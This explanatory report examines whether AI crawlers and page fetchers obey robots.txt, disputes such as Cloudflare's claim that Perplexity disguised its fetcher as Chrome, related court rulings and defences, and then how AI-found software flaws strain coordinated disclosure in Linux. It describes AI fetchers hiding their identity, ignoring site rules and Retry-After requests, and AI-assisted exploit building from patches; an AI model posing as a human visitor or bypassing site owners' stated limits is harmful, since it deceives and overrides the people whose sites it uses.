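Many of the bots also made few visits, so a handful of requests could decide a score. Because Kim and colleagues identified bots by their declared names, a scraper posing as GPTBot would have counted against OpenAI. This problem affects low scores more than high ones, because an impostor that wants a site's content is unlikely to obey robots.txt. False names therefore can't easily explain a score of 1.0.

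The study's larger gap is that most visits did not come from a known bot. Some of those visitors were presumably people, and others may have been scrapers disguised as people, but the study has no compliance ratio for any of them, so its averages cover only the bots that identified themselves. An operator that plans to ignore robots.txt has an obvious reason not to identify its bot, so the true compliance rate among automated visitors could well be lower.

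### Which crawlers kept their word on test sites

Liu and colleagues built two small websites to test whether crawlers obey robots.txt. One site disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and watched which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt. The seven were GPTBot, OpenAI's search crawler, and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded robots.txt and then downloaded pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which loads pages for ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file. These results match the Duke scores for GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and Bytespider, which makes it less likely that the peculiarities of one site misled either team.

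ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, a program that loads a page when a person asks an AI assistant something. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues tested such fetchers by asking assistants to open pages that robots.txt disallowed. ChatGPT-User and Meta's fetcher both read robots.txt and did not load the pages.

The results were very different for small developers' apps in ChatGPT's store, which fetched pages through 23 separate crawlers. Only one of these read robots.txt and obeyed it. Twenty never downloaded the file, one usually skipped it, and one tried to read it but had a bug. Someone whom ChatGPT refused a page could therefore have got it through one of these apps, which would be a case of displacement, but the test did not measure how many people switched.

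### TollBit's bypass figures

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, has tracked how often these bots bypass robots.txt on its customers' sites since late 2024. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI bot requests that did so rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. An earlier edition counted more than 26 million such requests in March 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that the share had reached about 30% by the last quarter of 2025, with a high of 42% for ChatGPT-User.

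The press reported a figure of about 15% for the first half of 2026, but it can't be compared directly with the much higher figures for 2025. PPC Land describes it as the share of identified page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses on European sites. The 2025 figures were shares of requests, covered all types of AI bot and were not limited to Europe. The 2026 report also counted sites, and found that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and a fetcher called Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed them by name. In that count, a fetcher that took one forbidden page from a site would count the same as one that took a thousand.

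Even the 2025 percentages, which do share a denominator, are hard to interpret. They divide forbidden requests by all AI bot requests, including those to sites that allow bots. If a bot ignores robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over many sites, 10% of its requests are bypasses when 10% of the sites disallow it, and 30% are when 30% do, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Publishers were adding restrictions throughout this period.

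The bypass rate can also rise because other crawlers obey the rules. Suppose AI bots make 100 requests, 10 of which break the rules. If more sites then disallow crawlers and the obedient ones make 50 fewer requests, the same 10 violations become 20% of the total. Logs don't record the visits that obedient crawlers chose not to make, so nobody can tell from TollBit's figures how much scraping the norm prevents, and a bypass rate of 13% does not mean that it prevents the other 87%.

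TollBit also has a commercial interest in finding that robots.txt fails, because publishers who believe this have more reason to buy its bot paywall. It counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, including those from fetchers whose operators openly say that the file may not apply to them. In June 2025, 73% of a group of its customers' sites disallowed GPTBot, several times the share in broader surveys of popular sites, and a sample with more rules will tend to record more violations.

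The European results call for the same caution. In TollBit's 2026 sample of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American one. The median European site also had four times as much AI scraping. Two other bot-monitoring companies, Cloudflare and DataDome, did not see the same regional gap in scraping, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026). Neither company's data covered the gap in obedience.

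Low violation counts can also mislead because, as PPC Land notes, a bot cannot break a rule that nobody has written. A newer fetcher may look well behaved only because few site owners have heard of it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit also misses agents that work through an ordinary browser. It reports that Perplexity's Comet browser shows up in site logs as Chrome.

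### Independent tests in autumn 2026

Chen and colleagues, most of them at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, found a way to identify fetchers without relying on their self-reported names. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they ran. Each address contained a tag for the service being asked, so any request for that address showed which service had caused it. Each page also contained a code that a model could not guess, so the researchers could tell whether an answer came from the page.

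Of the three fetchers Chen and colleagues compared, only Anthropic's requested robots.txt, and it had done so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file, and the researchers saw no request for it that they could trace to xAI, the maker of the Grok models. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser and typically sent six requests per question, while the other two sent one. In a log that recorded only declared names, much of its traffic would have looked like human visitors.

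The test sites' robots.txt files allowed all crawlers, so no service broke a rule during these tests. But a fetcher that never reads the file cannot follow it, which rules out compliance by ChatGPT-User and very probably by xAI's fetcher. The evidence that Anthropic's fetcher obeys is less direct. It read the file, and Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on a site that banned it.

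ChatGPT-User passed that harder test in November 2024, when it read a ban and obeyed it. In December 2025, PPC Land reports, OpenAI removed the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt from its documentation. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. OpenAI still says site owners can use robots.txt to refuse GPTBot and its search crawler. The tests in which GPTBot obeyed a ban date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests by Chen and colleagues did not cover training crawlers.

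Counting requests also understates how much a service uses a page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all keep copies of the pages they fetch and use them to answer other users' questions. One visit in a publisher's log may therefore correspond to many answers, and assistants may keep using a stored copy for a while after the site's owner adds a ban.

Services that read robots.txt did not necessarily respect a website's other requests. A server under strain can send a Retry-After message, which asks a visitor to wait a stated time before trying again. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with robots.txt. None of the services waited as asked, although Anthropic's fetcher usually gave up after one failed attempt and so added little to the load. xAI's fetcher sent several requests at once whether or not the server was failing.

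## Scrapers and assistants that bypass robots.txt, and what stops them

OpenAI, Perplexity and Google get around robots.txt by declaring that it doesn't apply to their user-triggered fetchers. Companies have also reached pages that robots.txt forbids by hiding their bots' identity or by paying a scraping firm to fetch the pages.

### When a person asks for the page

OpenAI justifies its exemption from robots.txt by saying that a user initiates each visit. PPC Land reports that Google added Google-Agent to its own list of exempt fetchers in March 2026, a month after Anthropic confirmed that all three of its bots obey the file.

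The argument for the exemption is that an assistant opening one page for one person is arguably doing a browser's job. Chrome doesn't read robots.txt before opening a page, and nobody expects it to, because the file is meant for programs that crawl the web on their own. Readers are already allowed to use software that removes ads or reads a page aloud, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't be allowed to have ChatGPT read a page for them.

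Publishers reply that such a visit earns them nothing. In *Your site, your rules*, a 2026 post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Lee and Becker argue that an advertisement on a page shows that its owner wanted a person to see it. People who get their answer from an assistant rarely visit the page. Among publishers without licensing deals, the share of users who clicked through from AI platforms fell from 0.8% to 0.27%, according to TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026).

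The browser comparison fits best when a program shows the page to the person who asked and keeps nothing. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all store pages and use them to answer other people's questions. The comparison fits badly there, because the stored copies are much closer to what a search crawler collects.

The exemption also leaves site owners with a poor choice. If they disallow both ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler, their site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, because OpenAI obeys the ban on the search crawler. But ChatGPT can still open their pages whenever a user asks. This poses little risk to OpenAI's reputation, since it announced the exemption and two large competitors have one too.

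### Perplexity and the disguised visitor

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to fetch web pages. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and the company sells tools for blocking bots. Its engineers set up new domains that no search engine had listed, banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. They then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when the declared bots were blocked, a visitor that looked like Chrome on a Mac fetched the pages from internet addresses that Perplexity had not published. Cloudflare estimated this disguised traffic at three to six million requests a day across its network. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped trying to fetch pages after reading the ban in robots.txt.

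Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. It said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that an assistant acting for a person is not a bot. The first point casts doubt on Cloudflare's daily total, which Cloudflare had to infer from traffic patterns. It does little to explain the test results, because almost nobody else knew the test domains existed and the visits followed questions to Perplexity. The second point might justify ignoring robots.txt, but not posing as Chrome to return after a site refused it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

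Amazon had a similar dispute with Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Any company in that position has a reason to hide its bot, because sites can block a bot more easily when they can identify it. Lee and Becker acknowledge that this incentive is strongest for newcomers. Most sites would lose too much by blocking a crawler that Google uses for both search and AI training, but they lose almost nothing by blocking a start-up's.

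### Scraping firms for hire

A company whose own crawler obeys robots.txt can also buy the forbidden pages from someone else. TollBit analysed nearly 40 vendors of scraping services or tools. It bought top-tier subscriptions and pointed the scrapers at its own server. None of them read robots.txt before taking a page, and all of them posed as ordinary browsers. When TollBit tried them on 30 well-known publishers' sites, some retrieved the full text of paywalled articles. They regularly got past paywalls that send the whole article to the reader's browser and only hide it there. In the three cases where the scrapers failed completely, the site's server had withheld the text. TollBit's commercial interest is a reason for caution here too.

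In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping suppliers, describing two of the suppliers as "a Lithuanian data scraper" and "a former Russian botnet" (Reddit, 2025). The third, a Texas company called SerpApi, sends automated searches to Google and sells the results, which include snippets of Reddit posts, so it doesn't need to visit Reddit. SerpApi's customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

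A firm like this has no reputation with publishers to protect, because it sells ways to get past their defences. Its customer may have one, but the website's log shows only what looks like a person using Chrome. The compliance rate of the customer's own crawler can therefore stay at 100% while displacement rises, and the customer may be paying for that displacement.

### What the courts have decided

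Crawlers can simply ignore robots.txt, and US courts have so far refused to treat it as an access control. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim and compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding* on Eric Goldman's blog.

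Ziff Davis tried again, this time arguing from the norm. It claimed that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt, and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file, then reconfigured GPTBot to ignore it after employees found that obeying hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, held that these claims would not help Ziff Davis even if true, because the file has no effect on a crawler unless its maker chooses to heed it, no matter how many other makers do. Stein did not decide whether OpenAI had done what Ziff Davis alleged. In the independent tests of 2024 and 2025, GPTBot obeyed total bans.

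The decision covers only the DMCA's rule on circumvention. According to Eric Goldman's blog, courts have not settled whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law.

Websites with a real barrier have a better chance in court. Reddit's case concerns SearchGuard, a system Google built to keep bots out of its search results. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a barrier that lets every human through does not control access. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for a home's residents, and let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). It also held that Perplexity could be directly liable, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set the parameters and run the queries itself.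 Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

If other courts follow this reasoning, buyers will no longer be able to leave the legal risk with their suppliers. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a million unlawful queries could cost at least $200 million. Novaknown reports that SerpApi has about 42 staff and revenue of a few million dollars, so it could not pay that much. The threat of damages would mainly affect its richer customers.

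Google has done worse than Reddit in defending the same barrier. *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*, from Search Engine World, reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed Google's claims about search results that contain no copyrighted content in July 2026. The judge dismissed the rest on 9 November but gave Google until the end of the month to amend its complaint. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that this did not make scraping lawful. Google had not shown that the owners of the copyrighted material had authorised SearchGuard to protect it, whereas Reddit had described what its agreement with Google required. A website that puts up a barrier may therefore still lose if it can't show whose copyright the barrier protects.

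Amazon relied on anti-hacking law instead. In March 2026 a district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The judges found that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Comet takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

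The ruling resembles OpenAI's argument that a user's request is not crawling, but it may not protect ChatGPT-User, which contacts websites from addresses that OpenAI publishes as its own. The judges said the outcome could be different if a company's servers contacted a website directly or if an agent had more autonomy. They also left Amazon free to sue over its terms of service.

Lawsuits can restrain a company that has assets and an address, including one that hires others to scrape. They do much less against an operator nobody can identify.

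### The European code of practice

The European Union made part of the norm a written commitment in July 2025, when it published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and not to circumvent effective technical barriers such as paywalls. The promise also covers crawlers run on their behalf, so under the code's terms a company cannot avoid it by hiring a scraping firm.

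The robots.txt commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers only the collection of training data. It doesn't cover fetchers that load a page to answer a user's question, which OpenAI and Google claim are exempt from robots.txt. Signing the code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU's AI Act does require model makers to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, whether or not they sign. The code mainly makes it harder for companies whose training crawlers already obey robots.txt to stop obeying it, as OpenAI did with its user-triggered fetcher, ChatGPT-User.

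### Cloudflare's categories and defaults

Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, can block visitors before they reach a website. Lee and Becker explain that it began sorting AI traffic by purpose on 1 July 2026. "Search" covers bots that index pages to answer questions later, "Training" covers bots that collect material for models, and "Agent" covers bots that act for a person in real time, including ChatGPT-User. Site owners can allow each category, block it only on pages with advertisements, or block it everywhere.

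Cloudflare also announced new defaults for 15 September. For domains that joined from that date, it would block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements and allow Search bots. Search Engine Journal reported that existing free-plan customers who had not changed their settings would move to the same defaults. Few owners change defaults, so this could matter more than any new control.

Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. The boldest part of Cloudflare's plan was to block all three crawlers on any site that blocked training, but on 15 September the company announced instead that sites could refuse training and stay in search, under a model shared with the three companies (Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026)). A site's refusal now becomes a rule in its robots.txt file. According to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training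 Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), Google and Apple honour such opt-outs, and Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027.

For the biggest search companies, then, Cloudflare has gone back to relying on a voluntary norm, probably because its customers want to stay in search results. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training but fewer than 1% block search. The planned block would have removed the sites that refuse training from Google.

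Cloudflare has more leverage over smaller bot operators. It blocks bots by default unless it has verified them. To be verified, an operator must identify its bot honestly and not abuse its access, and a bot that misuses content against a site's stated wishes loses its verification. These rules stop honestly identified bots that a site owner doesn't want. They also give careless operators a reason to comply, because exclusion from a fifth of the web's domains is a serious loss for a company that needs web pages.

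Determined scrapers try to pass as human visitors, and spending alone does not keep them out. TollBit reports that Google spent millions of dollars and tens of thousands of working hours on SearchGuard, yet SerpApi still got past it. But Schwartz notes that Google has lately been blocking many scrapers by other means, while its lawsuit was failing.

### Signed identities

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets a bot prove the name in its user-agent string with a cryptographic signature. The bot's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The bot uses the secret key to sign each request, together with the site's name and an expiry time. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can copy the bot's name but cannot produce a valid signature, and a stolen signature soon expires and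 won't work on another site. Few AI companies had adopted the standard by December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

Signatures protect a reputable operator from blame for what impostors do, and let websites admit its bots with confidence. They don't expose a scraper that pretends to be a person, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. In Friedman and Resnick's model, certificates worked because everybody could treat a player without one as a cheat, but a website that treated every unsigned request as a scraper's would lock out its human readers.

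It can also be unclear whose name a signature should carry. A platform may run automated visitors for thousands of customers, and a site might trust the platform but not every customer. Lee and Becker propose that each request also identify the operator behind it, even when it passes through several intermediaries. They concede that such a system may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

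### Puzzles and payments

Some websites make each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before they send the page. Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in 2025, works this way. The visitor's browser has to find a number that a standard scrambling function turns into a result starting with enough zeros. It can find one only by trial and error, but the server can check the answer at once. This method, called proof of work, takes very little computing for one reader, but the computing adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages.

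Proof-of-work puzzles add little to what a determined buyer pays for scraped pages. Suppose a puzzle takes one second and an hour of computing costs four cents. A thousand puzzles then cost about one cent, while scraping services charge up to $22.50 for a thousand pages, according to TollBit. Each puzzle would have to run for about 34 minutes to double that price, and no human reader would wait that long. Proof of work mainly stops crude crawlers, many of which can't run the puzzle. It also slows down people with old phones and shuts out anyone whose browser does not run scripts.

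A payment gate lets a bot's operator buy lawful access to a site. Under the scheme Cloudflare launched in July 2025, a site could respond to a crawler's request with a price, which the crawler's operator could pay or decline. PPC Land reports that a year later Cloudflare began to move from charging for each crawl to paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. Neither version works on a bot that hides its identity, because its operator can't be billed.

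The gate may still affect companies that could evade it. Let m be the price of a page at the gate, s the cost of having a scraping firm fetch it, and p·L the expected loss from getting caught, spread over the pages taken. A company that cares only about money will pay when

m < s + p·L

At the top rate that TollBit found, s is 2.25 cents, so a publisher that charges two cents would undercut the scraper even if there were no risk of a lawsuit. A defence that scrapers can beat is therefore still worth having if beating it is expensive, because it raises s. The comparison is less favourable to publishers when a scraping firm fetches a page once and sells it to many customers, since each customer then pays only part of the cost.

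### What blocking costs the sites

Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce human readership. The Rutgers and Wharton researchers found a 7% fall in traffic at news publishers, and PPC Land notes that it appeared in data on people's browsing, so lost bot visits alone don't explain it. The cause is less clear. Assistants may send fewer readers to sites they can't crawl, but a separate analysis found that AI systems still cite blocked sites.

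For a publisher with a million human visits a week, a 7% loss is 70,000 visits. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits on its customers' sites in late 2025. At that ratio, the same publisher would get about 32,000 bot visits a week. If both figures applied, it would lose more than two human visits for each bot visit it could prevent. The figures come from different groups of sites, and one bot visit can supply many answers, so blocking may be more worthwhile than this comparison suggests. But the publisher bears the loss alone, while competitors that stay open to AI crawlers may pick up some of its readers.

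Small sites have less choice. Their main problem, according to Lee and Becker, is that nobody can find them, so they can hardly refuse a search company that also wants their pages for training. Few could build anything like SearchGuard, so they depend on a company like Cloudflare to decide which bots to trust. That company can change its terms, as Cloudflare did when it dropped the Googlebot block. Bot operators depend on Cloudflare too, because a new search engine or academic crawler needs its approval to reach a large part of the web.

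## Coordinated disclosure when many people's AI tools find the same flaw

People who run flawed software can do little until somebody fixes it. Security researchers protect them through a norm called coordinated disclosure, under which the finder of a flaw reports it privately and publishes it only after an agreed time. The norm works while nobody else finds the flaw. In 2026 many people began using the same AI tools to look for flaws in the same code, and some maintainers stopped believing that secrecy was worth the trouble.

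### From private report to public patch

The finder first sends a private report to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The report usually includes a reproducer, which is code or a set of steps that triggers the flaw. The two sides agree on an embargo, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret while the vendor writes and tests a patch. Other companies that ship the same code may join the embargo so that their patches are ready on the same day. The vendor then releases the patch, the finder publishes the details, and users have to install the patch before attackers use the newly public information.

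The vendor gains time to fix the flaw before attackers know about it, and users learn about the flaw when they get the fix. The finder gets public credit and sometimes a reward, but could often earn more by defecting and selling the flaw to a malicious buyer. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) write in *Taking Stock* that such buyers will almost always pay more than the vendor will.

A vendor could abuse the arrangement by asking for silence and never fixing anything. Finders therefore set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not a patch exists. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. The usual deadline is now 90 days, popularized by Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The deadline puts pressure on vendors because, if they do nothing, their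 customers will eventually learn about both the flaw and the delay. Publishing an unpatched flaw also exposes those customers to attack, so the deadline works best when the vendor releases a patch before it expires.

According to The Decoder, security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day disclosure window rests on four assumptions: the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, anyone else will take a while to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers will need days or weeks after the patch is released to develop an exploit (code that uses the flaw).

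These assumptions are mostly about people who never agreed to the embargo. The probability that the flaw stays secret is the probability that everyone inside the embargo keeps quiet, multiplied by the probability that nobody outside it finds the flaw and uses or publishes it. Careful insiders can raise the first probability to nearly 1, but this doesn't change the second.

### How often two people found the same flaw before AI

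Researchers sometimes found the same flaw independently before AI tools existed. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other in 2014.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different parties find the same flaw, and their results differed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, covered more than 200 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years. Others found and disclosed 5.76% of the underlying flaws in a typical year, and 0.87% over 90 days. Herr and colleagues (2017) examined records of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, and found rediscovery rates of 10.8% for Chrome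 and 21.9% for Android.

The gap is wider over three months, the length of a standard embargo. In that time, someone else also found about 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with less than 1% of the flaws in the RAND data.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The flaws RAND studied came from a group that built working exploits and may have looked where other researchers didn't. Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing often finds different flaws than people find by reading code. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two reporters, including Google's own automated testing system. Their approach suits the question of embargoes better because an attacker can use the same kind of tool. RAND's sample was also small, with usable dates for only 127 exploits.

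Both figures probably miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw after its patch is out, so the records Herr and colleagues used mostly end there, and criminals don't file reports. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measured how often secret flaws became public, not how often another group found them in secret.

### What changed in 2026

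In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let anyone check out of an online shop without paying. The vendor replied that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports told Anand that once one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, many nearly identical reports follow within days. A member of Red Hat's cryptography team saw several independent groups using language models report a single flaw while it was still under embargo. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, called the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were sending duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

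None of these accounts gives a rate that can be set beside the 2017 figures, but they do allow a rough illustration. Suppose that finders turn up at a steady pace and that there is one attacker for every 20 honest reporters, a ratio invented for this example. If *a* is the number of attackers who find the flaw per day and *T* is the length of the embargo in days, then

chance that an attacker finds it during the embargo = 1 − e^(−aT)

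At the pace of the Chrome data from 2017, that chance is about 0.5% over 90 days. At the pace of Anand's shop flaw, with ten more reports in 42 days, it is about 66%, and cutting the embargo to seven days lowers it to 8%. Anand picked the shop flaw as a striking case, and it was probably easy to find, so most flaws will fall between these extremes. Still, a maintainer who expects many finders has reason to want a much shorter embargo.

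AI also helps attackers after the embargo ends. A patch shows which lines of code the vendor changed, and a skilled person can work backwards from them to the flaw. Anand did this with security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. This used to take experienced people days. In RAND's data, the median time to build a fully working exploit was 22 days, though those developers started from flaws without patches and needed exploits reliable enough for real operations. One quick success doesn't establish a new average, but it does mean that some users who wait for a monthly update will be open to attack for nearly the whole month.

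### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, tested the norm within about a week of each other. A team called Xint Code found the first, Copy Fail, in a one-hour AI scan and published it in late April 2026. A 732-byte script could give an ordinary user full control of a machine running nearly any Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu) released since 2017. The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail to hijack servers within days.

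The kernel's developers fixed Copy Fail on 1 April, about four weeks before publication. Techzine reports that nobody had told linux-distros, a private mailing list that distributions use to prepare their patches together. Distributions therefore had no warning that they urgently needed to ship the fix.

Copy Fail's finders had some reason not to use the linux-distros list. An embargo there starts with the first message, even if no patch exists, while the kernel's security team starts its embargo when a fix is ready. The team advises reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The security firm Qualys had recently decided to deal only with the kernel team because the policies differed so much. Alexander, who posts as Solar Designer and whose Openwall project hosts linux-distros, did not blame researchers for doing the same, but thought a carefully timed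 notice to the list could still work well in some cases. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, answered complaints by saying that the team had worked this way almost since 2005. No one broke a promise, but Copy Fail left users exposed because two groups that both practised coordinated disclosure had conflicting rules.

The disclosure of Dirty Frag followed the norm more closely but went worse. Dirty Frag combined two flaws in the Linux kernel's networking code and also gave attackers full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported it privately to the kernel's maintainers on 30 April. On 7 May Kim sent the details to the linux-distros mailing list under a five-day embargo, agreeing to publish early if a third party released the exploit first, according to the timeline quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*. A third party released it that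 same day. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that Kim then published a full description and a working exploit at the maintainers' request. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes how distributions then hurried to release patches.

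The agreement to publish early made sense, since once an exploit is online, secrecy withholds information only from defenders. But nobody could have punished whoever released the exploit. Kim called them an unrelated third party, and their identity is still unknown. The usual penalty for a leak is exclusion from linux-distros, which doesn't affect someone who was never on the list.

It is less clear that AI was to blame, because nobody outside knows whether the third party used it. Copy Fail had appeared a week earlier and, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, had a similar impact, so researchers may simply have gone looking for similar flaws. Dirty Frag is good evidence that an embargo can fail within hours, but weak evidence of how often AI will cause that.

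### The argument on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley coordinates security reports for several large projects and was receiving a flood of them from people using language models. The day before Copy Fail became a topic on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, Stanley asked its readers whether embargoes still made sense. In the opening message, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote of being "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop working on these flaws in secret.

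An embargo has drawbacks even when it holds. Stanley explained that handling so many reports privately was leading to more accidental leaks before patches were ready. Developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with the fixes. If the reports were public from the start, a much larger group could share the work. Bachmeyer (2026), writing later in the same thread, argued that secrecy slows down the patch and may bring no benefit. Another honest person who finds the flaw will only send the maintainers a duplicate report, but an attacker who finds it will harm users while the maintainers are still keeping it secret.

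Some of Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes, replying that AI companies promise not to train on business customers' data. They also estimated that new information takes about six months to reach a public model, far longer than the 90 days Stanley's projects allow. Both points address the risk that a model learns a secret from one user and repeats it to another, but they don't help if the second user's model finds the flaw by reading the same code. Defenders of embargoes also argued that searching with AI is slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw this way amounts to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. This argument gets weaker as the tools get cheaper, and the scan that found Copy Fail took an hour.

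The company ROI AI (2026) objected that public reports show attackers where to find flaws. It said it got good results by having language models search for engineers who describe flaws in public. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers no longer reply to bad AI-generated reports, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a report wasn't a duplicate. ROI AI sells AI services and had an interest in the outcome, but its argument that public reports help attackers doesn't depend on that interest.

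Someone made a similar objection in *Documentation*, a thread on the kernel's mailing list, arguing that even if anyone could find a flaw, few people may have found it, and publishing it alerts many more. The underlying disagreement is about what share of AI-found flaws attackers already have when the first honest report arrives. Duplicate reports show how many honest people found a flaw, but there is no equivalent count of attackers.

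Stanley settled on a middle position, planning to keep the 90-day maximum, remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and be careful about using public AI services on secret flaws.

### The Linux kernel's answer

In May 2026 the Linux kernel project added a rule to the *Security bugs* page of its documentation that anyone who used AI to find a flaw must treat the flaw as public. The project's reason was that several researchers keep finding such flaws at once, often on the same day. Anyone reporting such a flaw still had to keep the reproducer, the code that triggers it, off public lists.

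On 29 November Torvalds merged a rewritten version of the Linux kernel's rules for reporting security bugs, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. The reporter of an AI-found flaw now posts the fix and a description on the public lists, leaving out how to exploit the flaw. The reporter sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public fix. According to the new text, secrecy "would protect nobody" and would cause "a needless embargo" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). The private security list remains for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

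The usual limit on embargoes for other flaws is seven days. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, adds that a report will probably be dropped if the reporter leaves questions unanswered for longer than that. Newcomers may send only one report until someone confirms it is in good shape. This rule works like the dues that Friedman and Resnick recommended for strangers, and it stops a person with an AI tool from sending a hundred bad reports on the first day.

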